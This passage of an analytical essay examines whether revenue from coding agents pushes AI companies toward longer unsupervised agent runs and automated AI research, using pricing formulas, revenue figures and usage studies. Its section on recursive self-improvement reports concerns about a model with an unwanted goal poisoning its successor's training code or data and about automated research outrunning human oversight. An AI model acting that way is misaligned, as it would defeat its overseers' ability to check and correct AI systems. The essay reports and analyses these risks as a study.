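# Coding revenue as an incentive toward autonomous agents and automated AI research

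## Background: coding agents, automated AI research and the position before 2025

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task, reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished changes. Customers began paying for such agents on a large scale in 2025. These sales are now a large and fast-growing share of revenue at frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general AI models. Building those models also takes programming, so an agent that can do a customer's programming can do some of the company's own, including work on the next model. The incentive claim is that coding revenue therefore pushes companies to automate AI research faster than they otherwise would.

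### One task, from request to finished change

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in the part of a program that checks who is logging in. (The example comes from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a guide to OpenAI's agent.) The agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness. The model cannot touch any files itself. It can only write out a request, such as a command to print a file, and the harness then carries out that request. As Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's version, the work goes round in a cycle:

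1. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may change and when it must ask permission, and the programmer's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.
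4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Control then returns to the programmer.

To fix the login bug, the agent might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, rerun the tests, fix a style error that an automatic checker flagged, run the tests again and record the change in the project's history. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back.

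Code completion, the older kind of AI coding tool, has no such cycle. As the programmer types, the model suggests the next few words or lines, which the programmer accepts or rejects. If a suggestion breaks something, the programmer has to run the tests, see the failure and try again, so the tool is useful only while the programmer is working with it.

Supervision time is the human attention that one agent run needs for instructions, approvals and review. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in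 2023. An agent with a long time horizon may still need a lot of supervision time, because if it completes only half of its day-long tasks, someone has to check which ones succeeded.

### Charging for agents, and run-rate revenue

Companies sell access to coding agents mainly through a flat monthly fee per user, usually with limits, or through usage-based pricing. Usage-based pricing charges for each token the model processes, where a token is a word or piece of a word.

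An agent's total input grows quickly over a run because every tool call sends the whole history back to the model. In an illustrative case where the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each step, the model receives 580,000 input tokens over 20 steps and 1,960,000 over 40, more than three times as many for twice the steps. In general, if the prompt starts at *P* tokens and grows by *d* with each step, the total over *n* steps is *nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2, so in long runs it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

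Bolin explains how OpenAI avoids most of this. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the provider can store the computation it has already done and process only the new text, a technique called prompt caching. The work of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the run. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once, the harness also replaces it with a shorter summary. Providers usually charge less for the repeated text, but a longer run still brings in more money than a short one under usage-based pricing. Under a flat fee, it only uses more of the company's computing.

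Most of the public figures for this business are run-rate revenue: recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for instance one month's sales times twelve. Anthropic put its own run rate at about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 and over $5 billion by that August. The company did not take in $5 billion in those eight months. If sales climbed steadily between the two points, it took in roughly $2 billion. The measure suits a fast-growing company, and it is honest as long as nobody mistakes it for a year's income, but it assumes that customers who paid last month will go on paying. The stricter account is in the S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, which has to show what the company actually earned. (An amended version is an S-1/A.)

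Coding began to bring in substantial revenue in 2025. Anthropic (2025) fully launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. By September it reported that the product was generating revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, about a tenth of the company's total, and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

### Which parts of AI research are software work

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI, from writing training code to choosing and interpreting experiments. How much of it a coding agent can do depends on how much of the research is programming. The most useful breakdown comes from Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop that brought staff of frontier companies together with forecasters, academics and officials. It follows the two jobs that most such companies hire for. Research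 scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and set priorities. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks. Laid out in the order in which a project goes, the work looks like this:

| Part of the research | What people do | Is it software work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas | Form hypotheses, design experiments | Mostly not |
| Experiment code | Write training and test code, find bugs, make it faster | Yes |
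| Running jobs | Start runs on a computing cluster, watch for crashes, restart them | Yes |
| Reading results | Extract and compare the numbers, explain surprises | Partly |
| Deciding what to do next | Choose among directions, divide up computing power | No |

The row for reading results is hard to classify. Toner and colleagues assign the analysis of results to engineers but the interpretation of *unexpected* results to scientists, which seems right. Plotting a curve is a programming task, but working out that the curve looks good only because test data leaked into the training data also requires a lot of skepticism about the result.

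They also rank the work in four levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Several benchmarks existed for engineering and a few for experiments, but the workshop's organisers knew of none for the top two levels. Progress is therefore easiest for outsiders to measure at the levels where coding agents already earn money.

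The unautomated rows limit how much faster the whole team can work. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a team's work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose software work takes up 60% of the team's time and agents reduce that time to nothing. The team then works two and a half times as fast, and further improvement in the agents' coding cannot make it faster. Some of the workshop's participants expected AI research to go this way, with people as the lasting bottleneck. Others thought AI would come to do the remaining work too, removing the bottleneck.

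Companies benefit from partial automation. They use their own models internally, including unreleased ones, and Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using a new model before the public can. One successful researcher at the workshop reported that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

### Recursive self-improvement, and the case for fearing it

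Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each AI system builds a more capable successor, with people doing less at each step. The idea dates back at least to 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement is now a stated aim. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, like many AI companies, is pursuing it and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

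Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to the workforce again. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. A better model can be used to develop its successor almost immediately, whereas factories take years to start producing a better chip.

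Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. New ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so steady progress takes ever more research labour. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growth in automated labour and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the two cancel out. If *r* is above 1, the automated workforce grows fast enough to accelerate progress for as long as *r* stays there. Ho and Whitfill's estimates from past AI progress, cited by Chan and colleagues, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. If *r* held at that level after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

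The conclusion depends heavily on the "nothing else" assumption, as the paper acknowledges. Experiments need computing power, and if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that no such explosion can happen. Training runs can take three months or more, however many automated researchers there are. The estimates of *r* are also based on little data.

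One fear is that progress would outrun oversight. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to leave fewer outputs that people can read and less time to read them, while researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. Governments and the public would also have less time to react. For example, Chan and colleagues say AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one by one.

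Flaws could also pass from one model to the next. If a model with an unwanted goal writes the training code or training data for its successor, it could "poison" the successor, as Chan and colleagues put it. According to Toner and colleagues, companies already use models at a massive scale to filter training data and to grade answers during training. One company employee at their workshop was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by himself. Each of these uses can pass one model's faults to another. People still check much of this work today, and the worry is what happens when they can't keep up.

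The workshop's participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and warranted preparation, but differed widely on how likely it was, and one camp expected AI to plateau while still short of people in some key areas. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030, and says the acceleration might come about through AI speeding up AI research. The hopeful case is that automated researchers would find new methods for alignment, the field of keeping AI systems true to human intentions. Frontier companies take the danger seriously enough to set thresholds for AI research ability in their safety frameworks.

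### The incentive claim in four links

The argument from coding revenue to this danger is a chain:

1. Coding pays. Customers spend enough on coding agents to change a frontier company's finances.
2. Coding pays more for autonomy. An agent earns more when it works longer with less supervision time.
3. Autonomy in coding carries over to AI research. The training that makes an agent dependable on a customer's software also makes it useful on the company's experiments.
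4. The money therefore speeds automated AI research. Companies get there sooner than they would have done without it.

Each of these could fail even if the others hold. Long runs might bring in more revenue but no more profit if computing costs rise as fast as customers' bills. Paid software work mostly comes with a specification and tests, but much research does not, so skill at software work might not extend to research.

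The fourth link is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world in which coding never made money. Frontier companies have other reasons to automate research. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive them to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. These reasons would apply even if the companies had no coding customers.

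Revenue could also speed up progress in two ways. It could influence what companies train their models to do, in which case it matters that the revenue comes from coding. Or it could pay for more computing power, in which case revenue from other uses, such as reading contracts, would work just as well.

A financial incentive doesn't determine what a company decides. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic, days after filing confidentially to go public, suggested that the world might benefit from slower development of the technology that earned its revenue, provided that its peers around the world agreed and the deal could be enforced. Critics have long accused the company of advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

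### Motives from before the revenue

One way to examine the fourth link is to look at what companies wanted before coding agents earned any revenue. If they already intended to automate AI research, the revenue could have sped up that plan but not created it.

OpenAI introduced the first Codex in 2021, a language model with extra training on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. Today's Codex agent is a different product. The 2021 model turned written descriptions into short pieces of Python, and it solved 28.8% of the 164 small problems in OpenAI's own test with one attempt at each. GitHub built its completion tool, Copilot, on a version of the model and began selling it to individual programmers in 2022 for $10 a month. Commercial interest in AI coding therefore began well before there were agents worth paying for. This early interest is little evidence about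 automating research, and a flat fee for completing lines gave nobody a reason to want the model to work alone for hours.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its commercial emphasis, according to Fortune. In 2022, fearing that a release would feed a race, they held back a chatbot that staff later described as a match for ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it might prefer progress slow enough for a manageable transition, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. However, the company also argued that serious safety research needed experiments on the most capable models, which meant building them and so raising a great deal of money.

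Anthropic was blunter with investors. In a pitch deck that leaked in 2023, it sought up to $5 billion over two years to build models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Some people who followed the company closely felt misled because they had understood that it intended to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Others replied that "anyone" might mean only new entrants, or that a company can hold a lead without releasing its best model.

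The prediction is evidence that Anthropic expected a lead to compound, two years before Claude Code. It is weaker evidence about automated research, because the quoted passage doesn't explain how the lead would grow. Models that help build their successors would produce such a lead, but so would models that earn enough to pay for bigger ones. The prediction also comes from a pitch deck, which is meant to attract investors, so it probably overstates the company's ambitions a little.

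In September 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, demonstrated the company's model Claude to Fortune (2023) as a business analyst rather than a programmer. It summarised the balance sheet in Netflix's annual filing.

In July 2023, OpenAI set out the clearest plan to automate AI research in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to have 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured up to then, and four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The methods then in use depended on people judging a model's behaviour. OpenAI expected these methods to stop working because people won't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. It proposed building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then running it at scale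 with vast amounts of computing power. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike described the second step as asking that researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence.

OpenAI's stated motive for its plan to automate alignment research was safety rather than demand from coding customers. This counts against a strong version of the incentive claim, because the company committed people and computing power to automating part of AI research two years before coding agents brought in serious money. The plan covered only alignment, but how much that limits it is debatable. OpenAI called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and a system that can run machine learning experiments on alignment can presumably run them on other things. Some critics objected at the time that the plan gave the company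 a reason to push ahead with more capable AI in the name of making AI safe.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Sutskever and Leike had already left, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher, and by late 2025 it had set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, a description that does not mention alignment.

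## 2025 and 2026: how coding agents earn more by working longer with less supervision

### The revenue record

Coding agents became a multibillion-dollar business within a year of their general release. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and opened it to the public that May. Its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in November, according to the investment site inter.capital. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the figure was over $2.5 billion, more than twice what it had been at the start of the year, and that businesses accounted for over half of it.

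The company's total run rate was then $14 billion. It passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Some readers dismissed these numbers because they came from Anthropic. Willison replied that lying to investors in a fundraising announcement would be securities fraud, and that the S-1 would soon reveal the real figures.

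The S-1 appeared in October 2026, and an amended version in November added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16,956 million. Four such quarters would total about $68 billion, which fits the late-September run rate of roughly $71 billion that Nolan (2026) gives in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*.

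| Quarter | Revenue earned | Run rate around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | over $5 billion (August) |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about $9 billion (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | about $4.7 billion | $14 billion (mid-February) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | over $47 billion (May) |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $71 billion (late September) |

The two "about" figures are the totals in the filing minus the other quarters. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, roughly half its run rate at the end of that year. Revenue grew by 132%, 144% and then 47% over the first three quarters of 2026, according to the CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). By the end of October the run rate was about $81 billion.

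Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, took off later. It began in April 2025 as a command-line program and had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, according to *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. By early June it had over 5 million. In August OpenAI's head of Codex reported 20 million, a count that probably includes users of ChatGPT Work, the company's agent for office tasks. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) notes that no public data show how many of these users became high-paying business customers. The article puts OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $6.7 billion and its run rate that summer at over $40 billion.

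Another seller is Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. SpaceX, which owns xAI and trains its own AI models, bought Cursor in 2026.

### Whether coding is the largest source of revenue

Claude Code's revenue doesn't by itself show that coding is the largest source of revenue, as people often claim, though the incentive argument doesn't require that. Claude Code made up 18% of Anthropic's run rate in February 2026. Outside estimates cited by 虎嗅网 put it at over $14 billion in June 2026, a little over a fifth of the $65 billion the company's total was heading for.

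Anthropic also earns coding revenue through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and charges by the token. When a customer uses Claude inside another firm's code editor, Anthropic earns money that doesn't count as Claude Code revenue. Nobody outside the company knows how much. The best clue is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled about a million tool calls from the API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few percent. But a field's share of tool calls may differ from its share of revenue, and Anthropic warns that the sample overrepresents work with many steps in a row, such as repeated edits to a file.

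In February 2026 Anthropic's run rate outside Claude Code was about $11.5 billion. If 39% of that came from coding, coding as a whole would have been half of the company's revenue. That is plausible, given coding's share of tool calls, but it isn't established. Coding very likely brings in more than any other single use of Claude.

The S-1 doesn't settle the matter, because its revenue note divides sales by how customers pay. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.06 billion in usage-based sales and $3.22 billion in subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article about the filing from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Claude Code customers can pay either way, so neither figure measures coding. Anthropic also left out the number of paying subscribers and didn't separate individuals' subscriptions from those of businesses.

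The premise that coding is the largest source of revenue fits Anthropic much better than it fits the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that business customers now brought in more than half of revenue, and sales to them overtook the consumer business only in the third quarter, as 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*. Business sales include much besides coding, so coding can't have been OpenAI's largest source of revenue before the middle of 2026. Google still earns most of its money from advertising.

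Accounting differences also complicate comparisons between the companies. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic reports these sales gross, counting the customer's whole payment as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that this makes its headline figures look larger than those of companies that report net.

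### Paid agent time per hour of attention

Suppose one run of an agent lasts *L* minutes and needs *s* minutes of supervision. An hour of a person's attention then covers 60/*s* runs, or *L*/*s* hours of agent time. Under usage-based pricing, the customer pays for roughly that much work, so *L*/*s* measures how much a seller can bill per hour of human attention.

If *s* is 10 minutes and a run lasts 15 minutes, an hour of attention covers 1.5 hours of agent time. If the run lasts 4 hours and *s* stays the same, it covers 24 hours. With the same number of people spending the same time on supervision, the seller can bill sixteen times as much.

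To reach 24, the person has to start a new run every ten minutes, so that 24 runs are in progress at once. If the person watches each run to the end, *s* equals *L* and the ratio is 1, however long the run is. So the seller gains from longer runs only if the product lets people leave one run going and start another.

It is unrealistic to hold *s* fixed, because four hours of an agent's work leave more to check than fifteen minutes' worth. A simple correction is *s* = *a* + *bL*. Here *a* is the attention that any run needs, such as writing the instructions, and *b* is the extra attention for each minute the agent works, mostly approvals and review. The ratio becomes

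*L*/(*a* + *bL*),

which approaches 1/*b* as *L* grows. The table compares the two versions, with *a* at 9 minutes and *b* at 1/15, or four minutes of checking for each hour of agent work. I chose these values so that both versions start from the same point.

| Length of run | Agent hours per hour of attention, *s* fixed at 10 minutes | Supervision time when *s* grows | Agent hours per hour of attention, *s* growing |
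| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 13 minutes | 4.6 |
| 4 hours | 24 | 25 minutes | 9.6 |
| 40 hours | 240 | 169 minutes | 14.2 |

In the last column, the ratio can never exceed 15. Making the run ten times as long, from 4 hours to 40, raises billable time per hour of attention by less than half.

Whether a seller should reduce *a* or *b* therefore depends on how long its runs already are. With 15-minute runs, halving *a* raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.7, while halving *b* barely changes it. With 4-hour runs, halving *b* raises it from 9.6 to 14.1, while halving *a* raises it only to 11.7. As runs get longer, *b*, the supervision per unit of work, becomes the limit on revenue.

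There are good and bad ways to reduce *b*. The agent might make fewer mistakes or write better tests, so people have less to check. Or customers might just check less because of trust, boredom or deadlines. Either way, the seller's revenue rises by the same amount, at least until something breaks. This is the main reason to worry about the incentive, and it applies to any company that sells agent time by usage.

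### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out failed runs. If a run succeeds with probability *q* and the customer repeats it until it works, the task takes 1/*q* runs on average, each with its own bill and supervision time. The seller still bills *L*/*s* hours per hour of attention, but the customer gets only *q* times as much finished work as it would if every run succeeded. At a 50% success rate, the customer pays for an average of two runs per finished task. The seller earns money from failed runs in the short term, but may lose customers who notice.

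Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides evidence on *q* from about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each transcript and judged whether the user achieved their goal. Under the strictest measure, which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests, sessions succeeded 15% of the time for novices at the task and 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. These rates probably understate success, because many useful sessions end without a test or a saved change. Counting partial successes, the rates were 77% for novices and 91–92% for the rest.

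It also leaves out falling prices. Anthropic reported in its S-1 that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor, Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switches has to delegate about 1.7 times as many tasks to spend the same amount. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Usage still grew fast enough to add $5.4 billion.

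Agent time is also only a rough measure of token use. A faster model finishes the same work in fewer minutes, which lowers *L* without lowering the bill. More revenue doesn't necessarily mean more profit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice and recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

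Finally, the formula gives the most that a seller could bill for an hour of attention, but customers' budgets may limit spending to well below that.

### What users did with the agents

Anthropic's autonomy study, from February 2026, is the most direct evidence on *L* and *s*. It measured how long Claude Code worked on each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, far shorter than the four-hour run in the example, and hardly changed over several months.

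The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, became more varied, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

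The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that part of the growth came from users trusting the agent more and setting it harder tasks, and from improvements to the product. I find this reasonably convincing, though it rests on one company's data over a few months. If it is right, a seller can get longer runs from the same model by improving the product and waiting for people to get used to it.

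More experienced users also use automatic approval more often. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Part of this gap may exist because people who never came to trust the agent stopped using it.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in oversight, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That fits the data, but an interruption only helps if the person is watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

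On the API, people took some part in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Long, complicated jobs are harder to supervise step by step, so *b* may fall as runs grow because people give up on checking each step.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in supervision is a good sign because success rose with it, but it is weaker evidence about customers, since few of them know the tool as well as the people who make it.

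In the later study of 400,000 sessions, Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it also made most of the planning decisions, compared with 8 when the user kept control of the details.

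A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Under usage-based pricing, the customers who understand their problem best can therefore spend the most per instruction. *L*/*s* can rise when supervision improves as well as when it decreases.

Both studies measured turns and prompts only in interactive sessions, where a person is at the keyboard. This is an important gap, because Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity, and that use would include the least supervised runs. The 45-second median is therefore weak evidence about agents that work overnight or on a schedule. The evaluation group METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but that doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't measure running time.

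### Products that need fewer approvals

The companies changed their products in the direction the formula favours. In February 2026 OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex, which 虎嗅网 describes as a command centre, that let one person manage several agents in parallel. An April update let the agent operate a computer directly and take in up to a million tokens at a time. Between April and June Anthropic introduced Managed Agents, a service for running agents on its own infrastructure, along with scheduled runs and a secure store for the passwords and keys that agents need. A scheduled run starts without anyone typing a request, which removes most of *a* for that run.

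Anthropic also announced that subscribers who use Claude Code by hand in a terminal would keep their flat fee, while automated runs started by a script, which need the least human attention, would draw on a separate allowance at full token prices.

Flat-fee plans still give the companies a reason to limit long runs, but competition has led them to loosen their limits. In July 2026, hours after OpenAI announced 7 million weekly users for its agents, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI had already removed a cap on usage in any five-hour period. The most likely explanation is that developers who get used to an agent on a cheap plan later persuade their employers to buy it at usage-based prices.

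Anthropic's S-1 describes three generations of product: chatbots, assistants inside a single application, and "Virtual Collaborators", which take a goal and work on it for a long time by themselves. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company plans to give Claude more open-ended assignments, some lasting weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once. Anthropic also warns in the filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. In terms of the formula, the company expects *L* to grow a great deal and isn't sure that people can supply the *bL* that goes with it.

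### What the heaviest users spend

The filing's spending figures fit the mechanism, with some caveats. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so longer runs bring in more money for most of its business. In the third quarter, users on its plan for large companies who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users on that plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month.

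That comparison flatters the coding agent. It sets the heaviest users of one product against the average user of the others, and the two groups do different jobs. It also doesn't show how much of the $1,500 came from long unsupervised runs and how much from programmers typing short requests all day. (Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.)

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. The figure excludes individual subscribers. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. Some of the growth must come from customers giving the tools to more employees, which would raise revenue even if *L*/*s* stayed flat. The filing's retention figure can't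 be used to separate that growth from growth due to a higher *L*/*s*.

### Customers who cut back

Some customers found the bills hard to accept. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate "sticker shock" in June and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey covered AI in general, so it is weak evidence about coding agents, but such small savings might lead a finance department to resist a bill that grows with every run.

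An anonymous consultant told Axios that a company spent half a billion dollars in one month after forgetting to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. I wouldn't rely on this account. But accidental spending counts as revenue until it stops, and Willison noted that one such month, multiplied by twelve, would add $6 billion to a run rate.

Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its AI budget for the year. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison thought the most widely cited stories of this kind were overblown. An exhausted budget shows that staff used the tools far more than planned, which suggests strong demand. It also makes a limit likely next year.

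Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported, however, that some organisations had already pulled back from Claude Code because of its running costs. Forrester expected Anthropic to make the product cheaper before making it more capable, and the later fall in cost per task fits the first half of that forecast. Errors also hold customers back. Codex still made mistakes on complex tasks in mid-2026, and 虎嗅网 named reliability as an obstacle to selling it in heavily regulated industries.

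One proposed remedy is to charge for each completed task, which would change the seller's incentives. A speaker in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expected the company to move towards this pricing after customers saw their spending rise from nothing to $10 million because of individual developers' choices. With a fixed price per task, the seller would pay for failed runs and wasted tokens, so it would want agents that finish quickly and get things right. It would still gain from reducing supervision time, because a customer with the same staff could then buy more tasks.

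Customers can also take their money to a rival. Over the four weeks to August 10, 2026, Claude Code grew by an estimated 5.2% and Codex by 20.8%, according to the tracking firm TickerTrends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to models that users disliked and strong competition from OpenAI, with seasonal effects as another possible cause. If this explanation is right, customers wanted a better agent and could get one from a competitor, which gives each seller a reason to improve its agents quickly. Anthropic's run rate rose by about another $10 billion in October, so cutbacks had not yet outweighed new spending.

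## How far skill at paid software work carries over to AI research

The incentive claim depends on the skill that customers pay for also being useful in AI research, and much of it is. By late 2026, outside evaluators had found that the best agents could do software and research engineering that takes an expert days, if a computer could check the result. The agents did worse when they had to decide what to measure or which question was worth asking.

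### One experiment, from the idea to the decision

Take a team that wants to test a change to the way it trains language models. During training, the model's internal numbers shift a little after each batch of text, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of each shift. The team's recipe lowers the learning rate slowly over the run. A researcher suspects that lowering it earlier would give a better model for the same computing power. Her work might go like this:

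1. She picks this idea over dozens of others because of something odd in last month's runs. Commercial coding agents get little practice at this, since customers usually arrive with the task already chosen.
2. She designs the test: how large a model to train, how many runs to do, and which measure decides the matter, say the model's error on text it hasn't seen. An agent can propose a standard design, but its training rarely asks it to define success.
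3. She changes the training code and checks that nothing else broke. This is what customers pay coding agents to do.
4. She starts the runs and restarts any that crash. Agents practise this too, since it resembles operating any other software. The largest training runs are harder, because people watch them using rules of thumb and step in as problems come up.
5. She collects the numbers and plots them, which is also routine work for an agent.
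6. She decides whether the difference is real. Agents know the statistics, but paid software work seldom tests whether they apply them unprompted.
7. She decides whether the idea deserves a test on a much larger model, which could take weeks and a lot of computing power. Coding agents get almost no training for this.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the team trains three models with each recipe, and the new recipe lowers the error by 0.004 on average. Models trained with the same recipe also differ by chance, say with a standard deviation of 0.005. The standard error of the difference is then 0.005 × √(2/3), or about 0.004, which is as large as the improvement. To reduce the standard error to half the improvement, the team needs 13 runs of each recipe, or 26 in total instead of 6. If an agent reports an improvement after the first six runs, software tests won't catch the mistake, because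 the code is correct.

### Why checkable work carries over

Much of the recent improvement in coding agents comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method works well for coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

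Slow checks are inconvenient, and they also use a lot of compute. Checking ten thousand practice attempts takes about 830 machine-hours if each check is five minutes of tests, and about 1.9 million chip-hours if each is a day-long training run on eight chips.

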